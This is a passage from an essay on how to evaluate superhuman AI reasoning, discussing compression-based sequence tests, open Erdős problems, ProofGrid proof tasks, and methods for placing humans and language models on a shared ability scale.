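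Short rules can also be practically impossible to discover. Cryptographers design functions that are easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse, so a sequence produced by one could have a low calculated difficulty and still be too hard for every solver. C-test ONE avoids such sequences mainly because the reference models can't calculate these functions. The test contains only sequences, mostly from English-language and Western culture, so a high score is weak evidence about planning, scientific judgment or any other ability that the test doesn't involve.

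### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems are hard enough to test a superhuman reasoner. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, contains 68 open problems and is named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of such problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Those two successes, once confirmed by mathematicians or a proof checker, show that the system solved previously open problems and couldn't have copied the solutions from an answer key. The other 66 are much harder to learn from, because the system might have needed only a little more time or might have made no progress at all. Some of the statements could also be false or impossible to prove with the usual axioms.

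Low success rates also make it hard to tell systems apart. Suppose one system has a 3% chance of solving each of the 68 problems and another has a 1.5% chance. The better system has about a 13% chance of solving none, while the weaker one has a 64% chance of solving at least one. Testing both with larger budgets could help by showing which failures were due to lack of time.

Reporting the result as two for the machine and zero for people would be misleading, because Epoch included only problems that people hadn't solved. If a teacher gave a pupil only the questions that a classmate had answered wrongly, the pupil could hardly do worse than the classmate, even if she knew much less.

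Evaluators can learn more from failures if they know that a solution exists and is reasonably short. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, try to create these conditions with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in formal logic. Some tasks ask a model to write a proof, while others hide parts of an existing proof and ask the model to restore them. No model tested has solved the hardest tasks yet, but the problems and expected answers take only a few pages. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that failures on enormous problems reveal little because the model may have run out of space.

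Their proof checker ignores small slips in notation and identifies the first real error. An evaluator can therefore distinguish a model that carried out a good plan badly from one that had no plan. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. In such cases, the failed proof doesn't mean that the model couldn't recognise valid reasoning.

### Bringing people back in

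Evaluators could measure a specified group of people on the same scale as language models by giving them the easier sequences in C-test ONE and finding the difficulty at which they succeed half the time. So far, Hernández-Orallo has given the test only to language models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time at about 160 bits, judging by its estimated success rates at other difficulties. If the people did so at 60 bits, an invented figure, the model would be 100 bits ahead of them. Nobody would have to attempt a 160-bit sequence or impair the model.

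The comparison works only if sequences that require more bits are also harder for people. One certified sequence lists the US states in the order in which they joined the Union. It requires only 46 bits with Qwen3-14B and 9 with Phi-4-reasoning, because such lists appear many times in the models' training data. Most people would fail it, but some of them might find a purely logical pattern that requires 100 bits. These people's place on the scale would then depend on which sequences the evaluator chose.

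François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends that a test for both people and AI should not depend on knowledge that only people acquire. It should also avoid conditions that give machines an advantage unrelated to intelligence, such as fast reactions. The first recommendation now needs extending, because language models have absorbed so much human knowledge that a test can also be unfair to people who have read less than a machine. The original C-test may be fairer, because its letter series require little more than the alphabet.

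To find questions that people answer better than machines, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) places both in one item response model. For each question, it subtracts a representative computer system's chance of success from a skilled human's. It also checks how much experts disagree, because an ambiguous question could make the gap look larger than it is. This kind of statistical model can also help evaluators choose questions for connecting two scales. They need questions that neither group always gets right or always gets wrong. In the simplest version of the model, a system with a 73% chance of answering such a question correctly is one unit of ability above people with a 50% chance.

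People could also join SepaRank or SKATE. For example, a person could estimate the probability that France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, in French Guiana), which was another of SepaRank's questions. But the Princeton researchers suggest choosing strong solvers more often, so that proposers focus on differences between the best models, and this would gradually exclude people. Evaluators could instead have people compete with weak models, and have those models compete with stronger ones. SKATE's result with weaker examiners suggests that neighbouring ability levels can be linked this way, though each link adds error.

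The blog post *Measuring ASI* proposes having the AI system test people. The system must write questions that human experts can't answer even with their usual tools, and supply answers that people can easily verify.

A system with no special ability can exploit these rules. It could multiply two large secret prime numbers and ask people to factor the product, and it would win only because it chose the primes. The post therefore adds that the system must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried an earlier version, both relied on answers they had chosen in advance. Claude asked for the rule behind a list of ten words, then found that its own rule failed on the first word. A system that passed the corrected test would be better than people at those questions, but the result would not show how much better.

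Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions. They argue that uniform tests are wrong for all of them. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, their argument counts more against a single scale of general intelligence than against a scale for one ability, such as continuing letter series.

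Some purposes do not require a comparison with people. A company choosing between two systems needs to know which does its work better, and a researcher can track progress by testing old and new models together. But if a system improves from 130 to 160 bits on a test that no person has taken, nobody can tell whether it has just overtaken human experts or passed them long ago. An organisation that relies on human experts to check the system's work would need to know which.
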